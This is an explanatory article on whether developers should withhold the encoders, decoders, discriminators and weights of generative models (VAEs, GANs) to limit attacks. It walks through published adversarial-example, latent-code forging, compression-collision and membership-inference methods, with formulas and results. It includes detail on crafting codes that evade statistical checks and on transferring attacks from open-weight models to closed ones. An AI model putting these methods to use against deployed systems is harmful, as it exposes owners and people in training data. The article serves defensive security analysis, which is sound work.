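# Withholding the internals of generative models to limit attacks

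## What are a generative model's internals, and why withhold them?

A generative model is a program trained on a large collection of real examples to produce new data, such as photographs of people who do not exist. Developers use these models to make images, video and sound, and to produce artificial medical or financial records that they can share in place of real ones. Much of the research on attacking these models concerns two designs, the variational autoencoder (VAE) and the generative adversarial network (GAN). Each consists of two neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called weights.

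People who use a generative model normally see only its output. Its internals are the weights, the layout of the networks, the formula that guided training, and any helper network used in training. Many attacks are easier for someone who has these parts, so some researchers and security bodies advise developers not to publish them.

### The variational autoencoder

A VAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an input, such as a photograph made of 200,000 numbers, into a much shorter list of numbers called a latent code. The decoder turns a latent code back into a photograph. For each number in the code, the encoder gives the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program draws the number at random from that curve, so the same photograph can produce different codes.

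Training adjusts the weights of both networks so as to minimise a loss function, a formula that scores how badly the model is doing. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, a survey covering both designs, write the VAE's loss as:

$$L_{VAE} = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q(z|x)}[\log P(x|z)] + KL(Q(z|x)\,\|\,P(z))$$

Here $x$ is the input and $z$ is a latent code. $Q(z|x)$ is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to $x$, and $P(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to $x$ given $z$. $P(z)$ is the prior, a distribution of codes that the developer fixes in advance, usually a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one in every dimension. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over codes drawn from $Q(z|x)$.

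The part before the plus sign is the reconstruction term. It is large when the decoder, given the code for a photograph, makes something unlike that photograph. The part after the plus sign is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. When the encoder's distributions are Gaussian, a dimension with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ adds exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2)$ to the loss. A dimension that matches the prior adds nothing. Moving its mean from 0 to 2 adds 2, and narrowing its standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 adds about 1.8.

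The two terms conflict. The reconstruction term favours giving each photograph its own narrow region of the code space, far from the centre, where the decoder cannot confuse it with another. The KL term pulls these regions back towards the centre, where they overlap. The compromise leaves few gaps, so a code drawn at random from the prior usually decodes into a plausible image. To generate an image, the program draws a code and runs the decoder, without using the encoder.

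The encoder is still needed, though, when a task starts with an existing picture, as in compression or editing. Stable Diffusion and other latent diffusion image generators run their main process on latent codes. A VAE-type decoder produces the final picture, and the matching encoder converts any photograph that a user wants altered into latent codes. Attacks that researchers first tried on small, stand-alone VAEs therefore still have targets in current use.

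### The generative adversarial network

In a GAN, the generator does the decoder's job of turning a latent code into data. Its partner, the discriminator, takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *GAN-Leaks*, a study of privacy attacks on generative models, give the training objective in its usual form:

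$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

$G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from the code $z$, and $D(x)$ is the discriminator's score for the image $x$. $P_{data}$ is the distribution of real data, and $P_z$ is the prior over codes. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to increase the sum and adjusting the generator to decrease it, with the other network frozen each time.

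For example, if the discriminator scores every real image at 0.9 and every generated one at 0.1, the sum is about −0.21, close to its upper limit of zero. If the generated images become so good that the discriminator can't tell them from real ones and scores every image at 0.5, the sum falls to about −1.39. The second state is the goal of training, and developers stop when neither network is improving.

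The generator never receives a real image. It learns about the training data only through the discriminator, which receives the real images directly. The discriminator has no use after training, and Chen and colleagues note that developers normally discard it.

Image translation GANs take a picture as input, rather than random numbers, and return a changed version of it, such as a road scene with the raindrops removed. Anyone who can tamper with the input picture can attack the generator much as they would attack a VAE's encoder.

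### What a developer can hold back

"Keeping the model secret" can mean any of several things, because a developer can make a separate decision about each part.

| Part | What it is | Does using the finished model require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture description | The layout and size of the networks' layers | Yes, for whoever runs the model; no, for customers of a hosted service |
| Training code | The program that adjusted the weights | No |
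| Loss function | The formula that training minimised | No |
| Encoder weights | The numbers that turn inputs into latent codes | Only when the task starts from an existing input |
| Decoder or generator weights | The numbers that turn latent codes into outputs | Yes |
| Discriminator weights | The numbers that score images as real or generated | No |
| Gradients | The rates at which an output or a loss changes as an input or weight changes | No |
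| Control of the latent code | The power to see or choose the code behind an output | Only when users are meant to steer the output |

Some of these choices are linked. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can compute gradients with a line or two of standard software, so a developer who publishes both cannot withhold the gradients. Weights are hard to use without the architecture, but several popular file formats store the two together.

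The loss function is probably the least valuable secret in the table. Both formulas above are common knowledge, and an attacker can replace the developer's loss with one that rewards whatever damage they want. To minimise that new loss efficiently, the attacker needs gradients, which they can compute if they have the weights.

Training data is not part of the model, but Sun and colleagues point out that it can reveal a good deal about the model's parameters. They say owners sometimes share it to explain how their algorithm works. Owners publish the networks themselves, they add, to show off a product, to encourage others to improve it or, in the discriminator's case, to offer a tool for testing the work.

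### Four levels of access

Chen and colleagues sort attackers on GANs by which parts they can reach, and their scheme gives four levels.

An attacker with output-only access has a set of generated samples but cannot control how the model made them. Chen and colleagues call this the "full black-box" setting. With latent access, which they call "partial black-box", the attacker also has the latent code used to generate each sample, but not the model's weights. Developers grant latent access when they want to keep ownership of a model while letting customers adjust its output, as in software that makes a face older or adds a smile.

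An attacker with white-box access has the weights of the generator, decoder or encoder, and can therefore compute gradients. Chen and colleagues treat this access as normal in research, where people publish trained generators and code so that others can produce samples and check the results. It also arises when an institution releases a trained generator as a substitute for private records. An attacker with full-model access has every trained part, including a GAN's discriminator or a VAE's encoder. Chen and colleagues think this can happen with GANs only if the developers publish the entire model with its source code and allow fine-tuning, which is further training on new data.

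Other papers categorize attackers' access differently, which can make findings look more contradictory than they are. Sun and colleagues add an "internal" attacker, who has access to the training data and training algorithm and so can corrupt the model from the start. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts knowledge of the training data as part of white-box access. It uses "gray-box" for a range of cases with less access, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Its black-box attacker may be able to query the model, while Chen and colleagues' output-only attacker just receives samples.

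A website that uses a VAE to edit visitors' photographs reveals no weights, but each visitor chooses what goes into the encoder. Such a visitor does not fit obviously into Chen and colleagues' scheme, which they built around GANs whose input is a random code. The visitor has more power than someone with output-only access, but cannot see or set the latent code directly.

### What attackers want

Sun and colleagues divide attackers' aims into breaking the model and stealing confidential information from it. Attackers can break a model with adversarial examples or backdoors. An adversarial example is an input or latent code that someone has altered slightly so that the model produces a wrong or chosen output. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that leaves the model working normally until a trigger appears. Attackers can steal information through membership inference or model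 extraction. Membership inference is working out whether a given record was in the training data, which can itself be damaging if the data came from patients with a particular disease. Model extraction is building a copy of a model from its outputs.

These attacks target different parts of the model, so hiding a part helps only against the attacks that use it. Sun and colleagues list adversarial latent codes, membership inference and extraction as attacks on generators and decoders. They list only membership inference for the discriminator, because it generates nothing and its output is not worth copying. The encoder is a target for adversarial examples, but they think it is a poor way to get private data because the latent codes it produces are partly random.

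That judgement may understate the risk from the encoder. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Hilprecht and colleagues that used a complete VAE, including the encoder. The attack ran a record through both networks and took a small reconstruction error as a sign that the record had been in the training set. Randomness in the codes did not prevent this.

The argument for secrecy is weakest for backdoors. An attacker has to influence a model's training or supply a tampered model to plant one, and hiding the finished weights from the public prevents neither. A developer who downloads someone else's model may want more access to its internals to check for backdoors.

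### The case for withholding

The basic argument for withholding a model's internals is that attackers can use them to make their attacks stronger. Sun and colleagues write that adversaries who have the model's parameters "can design more detailed and personalized attacks", and they name adversarial examples and membership inference as two such attacks.

Access to the internals helps attackers because most of these attacks are searches. Suppose an attacker wants to know how closely a generator can reproduce a certain photograph, because an unusually close match suggests that the photograph was in the training data. With output-only access, the attacker compares the photograph with each available sample and keeps the nearest, which may not be a close match. With latent access, the attacker can vary the latent code and check whether the output gets closer, using a search method that needs no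 gradients. With white-box access, the attacker can compute gradients that show how to change the code at each step, and standard optimisation software finds a better match. Sun and colleagues describe all three variants and say that the white-box attacker can solve the problem "more accurately".

They advise developers to realise the discriminator's importance and "not to expose it". The discriminator is trained directly on the real records, and a network that has memorised its training examples, a fault known as overfitting, tends to give them high scores that reveal they were in the training data. The evidence for this advice was limited when they wrote, since they knew of only one study of such attacks, by Hayes and colleagues. But the advice is easy to follow because generating images doesn't require a discriminator. Withholding it mainly affects people who want to fine-tune the GAN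 or use the discriminator as a testing tool.

MITRE, an American non-profit, applies the same thinking as general policy in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems and of countermeasures. The July 2026 release has two entries on the subject. In "Limit Public Release of Information", MITRE tells organisations to restrict what they publish about the AI technology behind their products. It suggests that they consider withholding even researchers' names and the structure of departments, since outsiders might infer a model's architecture or data from them. "Limit Model Artifact Release" covers data, algorithms, architectures and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), including any that are merely "representative of those used in production". A published small research version of a company's commercial image generator would seem to fall under that wording.

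According to MITRE's descriptions of the attacks, someone who knows which architecture a company uses can build a more realistic stand-in model and practise attacks on it. An attacker who obtains part of the production model can use it directly to craft adversarial data. MITRE classes the gathering of public AI artefacts as "Realized", while some of its other entries are only "Feasible". For similar reasons, it suggests serving models from the cloud instead of installing them on users' devices.

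Another argument for withholding the weights comes from MITRE's entry on limiting the number of queries. Such limits can make attacks slower and more expensive, but MITRE warns that they may not protect against an attack on an offline model. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can count requests, notice odd patterns and close an account. None of this works once an attacker has a copy of the weights and can run a million trials unseen on a private machine. Keeping the weights private is therefore necessary for several other defences, whatever protection it gives by itself. This seems to me the strongest argument for withholding them, though MITRE's entries on limiting release cite no measurements of how much protection the policy gives.

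Vassilev and colleagues observe that a developer's choice between releasing weights and offering access through a hosted service affects which attacks are possible. They say model extraction is often a step towards more powerful white-box attacks, which attackers can carry out once they know the weights and architecture. Preventing extraction therefore helps prevent those attacks too. But they warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round the usual precautions, such as limiting queries or watching for suspicious ones. They also note that attackers can develop an attack on a language model with public weights and then use it against a closed one, so the protection a developer gets from secrecy depends partly on what other developers publish.

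### Are weights a key or a mechanism?

Cryptographers have long objected to security of this kind. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, so long as the key remains secret. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle far beyond ciphers, and they criticize designs that break it as "security through obscurity". By that standard, a VAE is unsafe if its safety depends on keeping its weights secret.

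A defender of withholding can fairly reply that the weights correspond to a cipher's secret key, and the architecture and loss function to the published cipher. The weights are a long string of numbers that nobody could guess. Two models can share an architecture but have completely different weights, just as two armies can use the same cipher with different keys.

Model weights lack two properties that make a cryptographic key reliable. The owner of a leaked key can replace it in seconds, but replacing weights takes a new training run, and the new model may share the old one's weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies in which separately trained models learned partly the same boundaries between answers, which helps explain why an adversarial example made for one model often works on another. Even one wrong bit also makes a key useless, but an approximate copy of a model can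 be good enough to prepare an attack on the original.

A generative model also reveals information about itself in ordinary use. Unlike encrypted text, which is designed to disclose nothing practical about the key, a model's outputs are supposed to resemble its training data, and each one is a small piece of evidence about how the model behaves. It is also impossible to calculate how much safety the secrecy of the weights provides. Vassilev and colleagues note that modern cryptography often has formal proofs of security under stated conditions, while widely used machine-learning algorithms have none.

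On most of these points, weights look more like the mechanism than the key. Neither word fits well for membership inference, because the weights carry traces of the training records, so releasing them reveals some of the secret itself. The remedy most in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle is to make those traces too faint to use. Differential privacy attempts this by adding random noise during training, which limits what an attacker can learn about any one record, even from the finished weights.

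Kerckhoffs's principle forbids relying on the secrecy of a mechanism, but it allows a developer to keep the mechanism private as an extra obstacle. Researchers who test defences already follow this principle. Vassilev and colleagues say that the main reason for studying white-box attacks is to find out how a system holds up against the worst-case adversary. A developer can run that test, fix what it exposes, and still keep the encoder and the discriminator private to make attacks slower and more expensive.

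## How does an attacker use an encoder, a decoder or a loss function?

The published methods for making adversarial examples show which parts of a model an attacker needs, because each method specifies what the attacker minimises and which networks the calculation runs through. The experiments, most of them from 2016 to 2019, used small models and mostly pictures between 28 and 64 pixels across, so their success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The parts that each attack requires follow from its formula, so they would be the same for a larger model of the same design.

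### A picture that changes on the way

*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a hypothetical sender and receiver who share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender transmits only a picture's latent code, and the receiver decodes it. An attacker has no access to the transmitted data, but has a copy of the VAE and can show pictures to the sender.

The attacker slightly alters the pixels of a kitten photograph and posts it on a web page. The sender sees a kitten and passes it on. The receiver sees something else, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. Kos and colleagues add that the sender and receiver can be separated by time. For example, a surveillance system might compress its video for storage and analyse it later, when the footage shows what the attacker wants.

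Secrecy is difficult in this scenario because every sender needs the encoder and every receiver needs the decoder. A popular compression program would put both on a very large number of devices, and an attacker needs access to only one of those devices.

Kos and colleagues attacked ordinary VAEs and VAE-GANs, which are VAEs whose decoder also trains against a discriminator. They assumed the attacker has the whole model and a few examples of the kind of picture the receiver is supposed to see.

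### Three ways to compute the change

Kos and colleagues tried three attacks, all of which solve the same problem. If $x$ is the original picture and $x^*$ is the altered one, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{x^*}\; \lambda\,\lVert x - x^*\rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}(x^*)$$

The part before the plus sign is the L2 distance between the two pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. $\mathcal{L}$ is the attack loss, which is small when the model does what the attacker wants. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A large $\lambda$ keeps the altered picture looking like the original kitten, but raises the risk that the attack fails and the receiver also sees a kitten. A program computes how the sum would change with each pixel, adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce the sum, and repeats this up to a thousand times. The model's weights stay fixed.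 Sun and colleagues give the same kind of two-part sum as the general form of such attacks on generators.

Only the attack loss $\mathcal{L}$ differs between the three. In the classifier attack, the attacker trains a small extra network, $f_{class}$, to read latent codes and name the kind of picture that each one came from. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{classifier}(x^*) = H\big(y_t,\, f_{class}(f_{enc}(x^*))\big)$$

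where $f_{enc}$ is the encoder, $y_t$ is the target class (say, "payment request") and $H$ is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that shrinks as the classifier gives the target class a higher probability. This lets the attacker reuse the many known methods for misleading classifiers. It also requires labelled examples from at least two classes, and it works only as well as the classifier does.

The VAE-loss attack takes the model's training loss and makes one substitution. The reconstruction term compares the output with $\hat{x}_t$, the model's reconstruction of a target picture, instead of with the input:

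$$\mathcal{L}_{VAE}(x^*) = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q(z|x^*)}[\log P(\hat{x}_t|z)] + KL(Q(z|x^*)\,\|\,P(z))$$

Each step of the search has to run both the encoder and the decoder, and then compute gradients back through both.

For the latent attack, the attacker runs the encoder once on the target picture $x_t$ to get its code, $z_t$. The search then tries to give the altered picture the same code:

$$\mathcal{L}_{latent}(x^*) = \lVert z_t - f_{enc}(x^*)\rVert_2$$

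This formula includes neither the decoder nor the training loss, and the attacker picks the distance. Kos and colleagues used L2 because they assumed that distances between latent codes behave roughly like ordinary distances. Hiding the decoder or the training loss would therefore not stop the latent attack. This is an inference from the method, since Kos and colleagues had the whole model and did not test the attack without parts of it. They used the decoder to check whether each attack had worked. An attacker without one would have to send the picture without checking it, or test it first on a public service that ran the same model.

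For the same reason, the classifier attack does not need the decoder. Its gradients pass through the encoder and the attacker's own classifier.

### How well the three attacks worked

Kos and colleagues tested the attacks on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (celebrities' faces). For MNIST and SVHN, they reported the average size of the change and how long it took to make 1,000 adversarial examples.

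| Attack | Mean L2 change, MNIST | Seconds per 1,000, MNIST | Mean L2 change, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| VAE-loss | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

On MNIST, the latent attack made the smallest changes and was the fastest. The VAE-loss attack took about three times as long because it ran the decoder at every step. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so an L2 change of 2.96 is roughly 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is clearly visible. Yet when Kos and colleagues added random noise of the same size as their adversarial changes, the model's reconstructions hardly changed.

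The classifier attack gave misleadingly good results on MNIST. It drove the extra classifier's accuracy to almost zero, and nearly every wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted, but the decoder's pictures often showed a different digit. When the target was a 4, none of the pictures passed the researchers' test for a 4, and most looked like a 5. On SVHN, the researchers could not find any value of $\lambda$ that made this attack effective, so the small change of 1.77 in the table comes from a failed attack.

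The latent attack did much better than the VAE-loss attack on SVHN. Kos and colleagues judged that the model turned about 85 out of 100 altered photographs into convincing zeros, against about 5 for the VAE-loss attack. This comparison somewhat overstates the latent attack's advantage, because that attack also made larger changes to the photographs (2.80 against 2.36). Two of a sample of 12 photographs altered by the latent attack already looked like zeros before the model processed them.

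The order was reversed on faces. The VAE-loss attack gave better likenesses of the target than the latent attack and needed a slightly smaller change (8.98 against 9.78). Kos and colleagues judged these results by eye, since faces do not fall into natural classes as digits do, but the results are still some evidence that an attacker can gain from having the decoder as well as the encoder.

The choice of target also made a large difference. When Kos and colleagues aimed the latent attack at a single handwritten 8, it never produced an image that their classifier labelled as an 8. When they aimed it at the average code of all the 8s in the training data, it succeeded between 12% and 100% of the time, depending on the starting digit. A good collection of examples may therefore help an attacker more than access to more of the model.

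### Why the encoder's weights help

A toy encoder shows what an attacker gains from the weights. Suppose that a picture has just two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and that the encoder turns them into one number:

$$z = 2a + 0.1b$$

Both pixels in the original picture are 0.5, so the code is 1.05. The attacker wants the receiver to see a picture with $a = 0.675$ and $b = 1$, whose code is 1.45. The attacker therefore has to raise the code by 0.4.

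Someone who knows the weights can see that $a$ counts for twenty times as much as $b$, so nearly all of the change should go into $a$. The most efficient direction is that of the gradient, (2, 0.1), and the shortest change that works has length

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{2^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.20$$

This raises $a$ from 0.50 to about 0.70 and $b$ from 0.50 to 0.51. An attacker who did not know the weights and changed only $b$ would have to raise it by 4.0, which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Turning the original into the target picture would take a change of 0.53.

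The altered picture and the target now have the same code, even though $b$ is 0.51 in one and 1 in the other. The decoder receives only the code, so it produces the same output for both. The attacker did not need to know anything about the decoder.

A random guess at the direction might not be too bad with two pixels, but it is nearly useless with hundreds. For a linear encoder like this one but with 784 pixels, a random change typically has only 1/28 (one over the square root of 784) of the effect of the best change of the same length. This probably explains why random noise did so little in Kos and colleagues' experiment. Real encoders are not linear, so the best direction shifts as the picture changes, and the attacker has to compute a new gradient at each step. An attacker without the weights could still estimate the gradient if the system let them submit many pictures and read the codes.

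### Measuring how well a model resists

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) developed a latent attack at about the same time as Kos and colleagues, and described it in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*. They measured the mismatch between codes with the KL divergence instead of L2, and found that it worked better for VAEs. The KL divergence takes account of the widths of the encoder's bell curves as well as their centres, so a given error in the centre counts for more where the curve is narrow.

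They judged the attack less easy than Kos and colleagues did. They ran it on 25 pairs of original and target pictures from each of MNIST and SVHN, with 100 different balances between reaching the target and preserving the original. Changes of a size that would mislead an ordinary image classifier barely altered the reconstructions. To get closer to the target, the attacker had to distort the original roughly in proportion, and no tiny change suddenly produced a different picture.

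Classifiers seem to have a tipping point, but Tabacof and colleagues traced it to the last step, which converts raw scores into probabilities. The raw scores also changed in proportion to the distortion. An attacker can change a classifier's answer by making one score overtake another, but has to get a whole picture right when attacking a VAE.

Tabacof and colleagues also tried to attack the output directly by minimising its distance from the target picture, but this only blurred the output. Kos and colleagues thought this sounded like their own VAE-loss attack, which they had found very successful, and noted that the earlier paper did not give the exact settings.

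*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018), which shares two authors with the earlier study, used a better measuring tool to compare the latent attack with an output attack. The output attack minimises the plain L2 distance between the model's output and the target picture, so it needs the encoder and the decoder but not the training loss. This time it worked, which suggests that even an attacker who prefers to aim at the output has little need for the developer's loss function.

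For each pair of pictures, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran an attack at 51 settings and plotted the distortion of the input against the remaining distance between the output and the target. They scaled both axes to run from 0 to 1. The area under the curve is the model's resistance score, and a high score means that even large distortions brought the output little closer to the target. The table below shows the scores multiplied by 100 and averaged over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA.

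| Architecture | Latent attack | Output attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE with fully connected layers | 25 | 27 | 26 |
| VAE with convolutional layers | 27 | 33 | 30 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 | 23 |
| DRAW, 1 step, with attention | 33 | 37 | 35 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 | 51 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 | 71 |

DRAW is a type of VAE that builds its picture in several steps. Its attention mechanism lets it work on one small window at a time. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that both features make a model harder to attack. They also reported that no attack on any of the models produced a good likeness of the target without visibly distorting the original.

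The bottom two rows show that having the decoder can help an attacker, but a developer who withheld DRAW's decoder could not hand out a working encoder either. Against 16-step DRAW with attention, the latent attack almost completely failed, with a resistance score of 95, while the output attack, which requires the decoder, brought the score down to 47. Tabacof and colleagues had pointed out that DRAW uses feedback from its reconstruction error as it works. Its encoder therefore depends on what the decoder has drawn so far.

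The score of 95 is also suspiciously high. An attacker could use no mathematics and simply fade the original picture into the target. If the model reconstructs pictures faithfully, its output would fade at the same rate, the curve would be a straight diagonal, and the score would be about 50. The search did much worse than that, so its score probably reflects the search more than the model.

Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) later offered a possible reason in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*. They argue that standard attacks make autoencoders look safer than they are. The attack program works out how to change a pixel by going backwards through the network one layer at a time. Some layers shrink the signal almost to nothing in certain directions, so the attack stalls even though a damaging change exists.

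Their remedy is to maximise a product of two quantities: $\Delta_z$, the change in the latent code, and $\Delta_x$, the change in the output. By the product rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla(\Delta_z \Delta_x) = \Delta_z \nabla \Delta_x + \Delta_x \nabla \Delta_z$$

If the decoder's layers wipe out $\nabla \Delta_x$, the other term still gives the attacker a direction. The full method, GRILL, applies the idea at every layer by multiplying the change in the output by the sum of the changes at all the layers before it. Ramanaik and colleagues report that GRILL made attacks significantly more effective on several types of autoencoder. They also found early signs of the same weakness in two much larger models that handle images and text, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

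GRILL is one of the better arguments for withholding the decoder. It uses the values inside every layer of both the encoder and the decoder, so an attacker who has only the encoder cannot run it in full. But it is designed to ruin the output, and Ramanaik and colleagues did not use it to make the model produce a chosen picture, as the kitten scenario requires.

### Compression programs with colliding files

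Image compression by neural network was a research idea when Kos and colleagues described their scenario, but it now has an official standard, JPEG AI. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues, 2024) presents methods for testing the standard against attacks that make the decoded picture differ as much as possible from the original.

In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) looked for different pictures that compress to exactly the same file. Such a collision could undermine a digital signature. If a program compresses a photograph before signing it, an attacker can swap in a different photograph with the same compressed file, and the signature will still be valid.

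Madden and colleagues attacked compression programs that have an encoder much like a VAE's. These programs round the encoder's code and then pack the rounded numbers into a file. Rounding has no useful gradient, so Madden and colleagues left out both steps during the search and minimised the distance between the unrounded codes of the altered picture and the target, as in the latent attack. When they let the search change every pixel, it either failed to get close enough or turned the altered picture into a copy of the target. They solved this by letting it change only one row of pixels in three.

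Madden and colleagues tested three neural compression models. For the two that use a design called Factorized Prior, the attack produced a collision every time at the three strongest compression settings. At the next setting the success rate was between 32% and 94%, depending on the collection of pictures, and at gentler settings it was zero. The third model, Scale Hyperprior, was harder to attack, with a highest success rate of 33%. They found no collisions for ordinary JPEG, but the neural models compress better than JPEG only at the settings where collisions occurred.

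These collisions support the inference about hidden decoders more strongly than Kos and colleagues' experiments do. If two compressed files are identical, any decoder, even a secret one, will turn them into the same picture. The search for collisions used gradients only from the encoder.

An attacker may not need the exact encoder. Pictures that Madden and colleagues made with one of the Factorized Prior models also collided on the other between 90% and 97% of the time. None collided on Scale Hyperprior, so the substitute had to be a closely related model. Storing some of the model's numbers at lower precision stopped the attack completely in their tests, without anyone having to keep the model secret.

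### Attacks through the latent code

A GAN that generates pictures from random numbers has no encoder to attack. But an attacker who can choose those numbers, called the latent code, can search for a code that makes the generator produce something it was never meant to. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) made a generator trained only on celebrities' faces produce handwritten digits this way.

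In one scenario, a website lets visitors create pictures and stores the results. An attacker could use it to produce pornographic or offensive images that appear to be the owner's work. The owner might try to prevent this by checking each code before running the generator. Legitimate codes come from the prior, usually a standard Gaussian, so a statistical test can reject codes that look unusual.

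Pasquini and colleagues built the check into their search. With $x_t$ as the target picture and $G$ as the generator, the attacker minimises

$$d(x_t, G(z)) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \omega_i \big(\mu_i - \tilde{\mu}_i(z)\big)^2$$

The distance $d$ is small when the output resembles the target. The sum penalizes codes that do not look random. It compares the average of the numbers in the code, the average of their squares, the average of their cubes and so on with the values expected for randomly drawn codes. These averages are called moments, and for the standard Gaussian the first four are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The weights $\omega_i$ set how much each mismatch counts.

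Pasquini and colleagues tried to reproduce 128 pictures from four collections that the generators had not been trained on. Between 99% and 100% of the forged codes passed the test. Honest codes would pass less often, because the test wrongly rejects 5% of them by design. A more suspicious owner might therefore look for codes that fit the distribution too well, although the researchers did not try this.

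Passing the test made the attacker's copies slightly less accurate. For a generator of small photographs that used a code of 512 numbers, the mean squared error was 0.0037 with the penalty and 0.0027 without it. Shorter codes gave worse copies, with an error of 0.0106 for 100 numbers. The attack also worked when the owner could choose the type of object in the picture, such as "cat" or "truck". It failed on generators trained on coloured digits, perhaps because they had learned too narrow a range of images. A type of GAN built on the ResNet architecture also resisted the attack, and Pasquini and colleagues could only guess why.

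The search needs the generator's weights but not the discriminator or the training loss. Pasquini and colleagues argue that attackers will often have the weights, because many websites run the generator in the visitor's browser to save on server costs, or use a pre-trained generator that anyone can download. Keeping a privately trained generator on the owner's servers, as MITRE suggests, would deny attackers the weights. The owner could also inspect the pictures before storing them, which would work even if the weights were public.

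Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, studied the same kind of weakness in VAEs. Unlike Kos and colleagues' attacker, theirs can alter the code on its way from the encoder to the decoder. The attacker looks for a code within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the unaltered code $z_0$ that either changes the decoder's output as much as possible or brings it close to a chosen picture.

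Lu and Chen state that their attacker can run the decoder on any code and see the result, but need not know its structure. However, their experiments use a standard method that follows the gradient of the decoder's output, which an attacker who can only submit codes does not have. Such an attacker could estimate the gradient from many queries, but Lu and Chen do not describe doing so. Their results therefore show what someone with the decoder's weights can do, but not whether keeping those weights secret would help.

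On MNIST, Lu and Chen made a VAE produce an almost completely black picture by moving its code a distance of 1.0. This was quite a large move, because the codes had ten numbers and a random code of that length typically lies about 3.2 from the centre. They also found that autoencoders with no randomness in their codes resisted attack better than VAEs. The difference was modest for digits, with scores of 0.049 and 0.043 on one measure, and almost vanished for faces.

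### Which parts each attack requires

Withholding the encoder would obstruct every attack here that starts from a picture, and withholding the decoder or generator would obstruct those that start from a latent code. None of these attacks uses a GAN's discriminator. The attacks on encoders don't apply to a service that only generates new pictures. Whether developers of compression and editing programs can keep their encoders private depends on where the programs run.

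In the table, "yes" means that the attacker computes gradients through that part.

| Attack | Encoder weights | Decoder or generator weights | Developer's training loss | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier attack (Kos and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Labelled examples from at least two classes |
| VAE-loss attack (Kos and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the standard formula is public | A target picture |
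| Latent attack (Kos and colleagues; Tabacof and colleagues) | Yes | No, except where the encoder depends on the decoder, as in DRAW | No | A target picture |
| Output attack (Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | A target picture |
| GRILL (Ramanaik and colleagues) | Yes, every layer | Yes, every layer | No | Only the original picture |
| File collision (Madden and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | A target picture, and the rounding and packing steps to check for a match |
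| Forged code for a GAN (Pasquini and colleagues) | None exists | Yes | No | Control of the code, and the distribution of honest codes |
| Altered code for a VAE (Lu and Chen) | No | Yes in the experiments; the stated assumptions require only queries | No | The power to read and change the code |

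## How much does hiding the model protect its training data?

Most attacks that start from an altered picture need the encoder's weights. But an attacker can try some version of membership inference at every level of access, so researchers can measure how much access to each part of the model helps. Chen and colleagues measured this most directly. They trained five kinds of generative model on photographs of celebrities' faces and attacked each one with increasing levels of access. They repeated parts of the experiment on hospital records and on the places that Instagram users visited in New York.

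### Searching for the closest copy

The attack measures how closely a generator can reproduce a given record. Chen and colleagues assume that if a generator is more likely to produce a record, the record is more likely to have been in the training set. A GAN has no formula for that probability, so they estimate it from the distances between the record $x$ and $k$ generated samples:

$$P(x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-L(x,\,G(z_i))}$$

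$G(z_i)$ is the sample that the generator makes from the code $z_i$, and $L$ is the distance. Each term shrinks exponentially as the distance grows. A sample at distance 2 adds 0.135 to the sum, while a sample at distance 10 adds only 0.00005. The attacker therefore loses almost nothing by keeping the closest sample and ignoring the rest. The task becomes a search for the code whose output is closest to the record:

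$$z^* = \arg\min_z L(x, G(z))$$

The remaining distance is the reconstruction error. If it falls below a threshold, the attacker classifies the record as a member of the training set.

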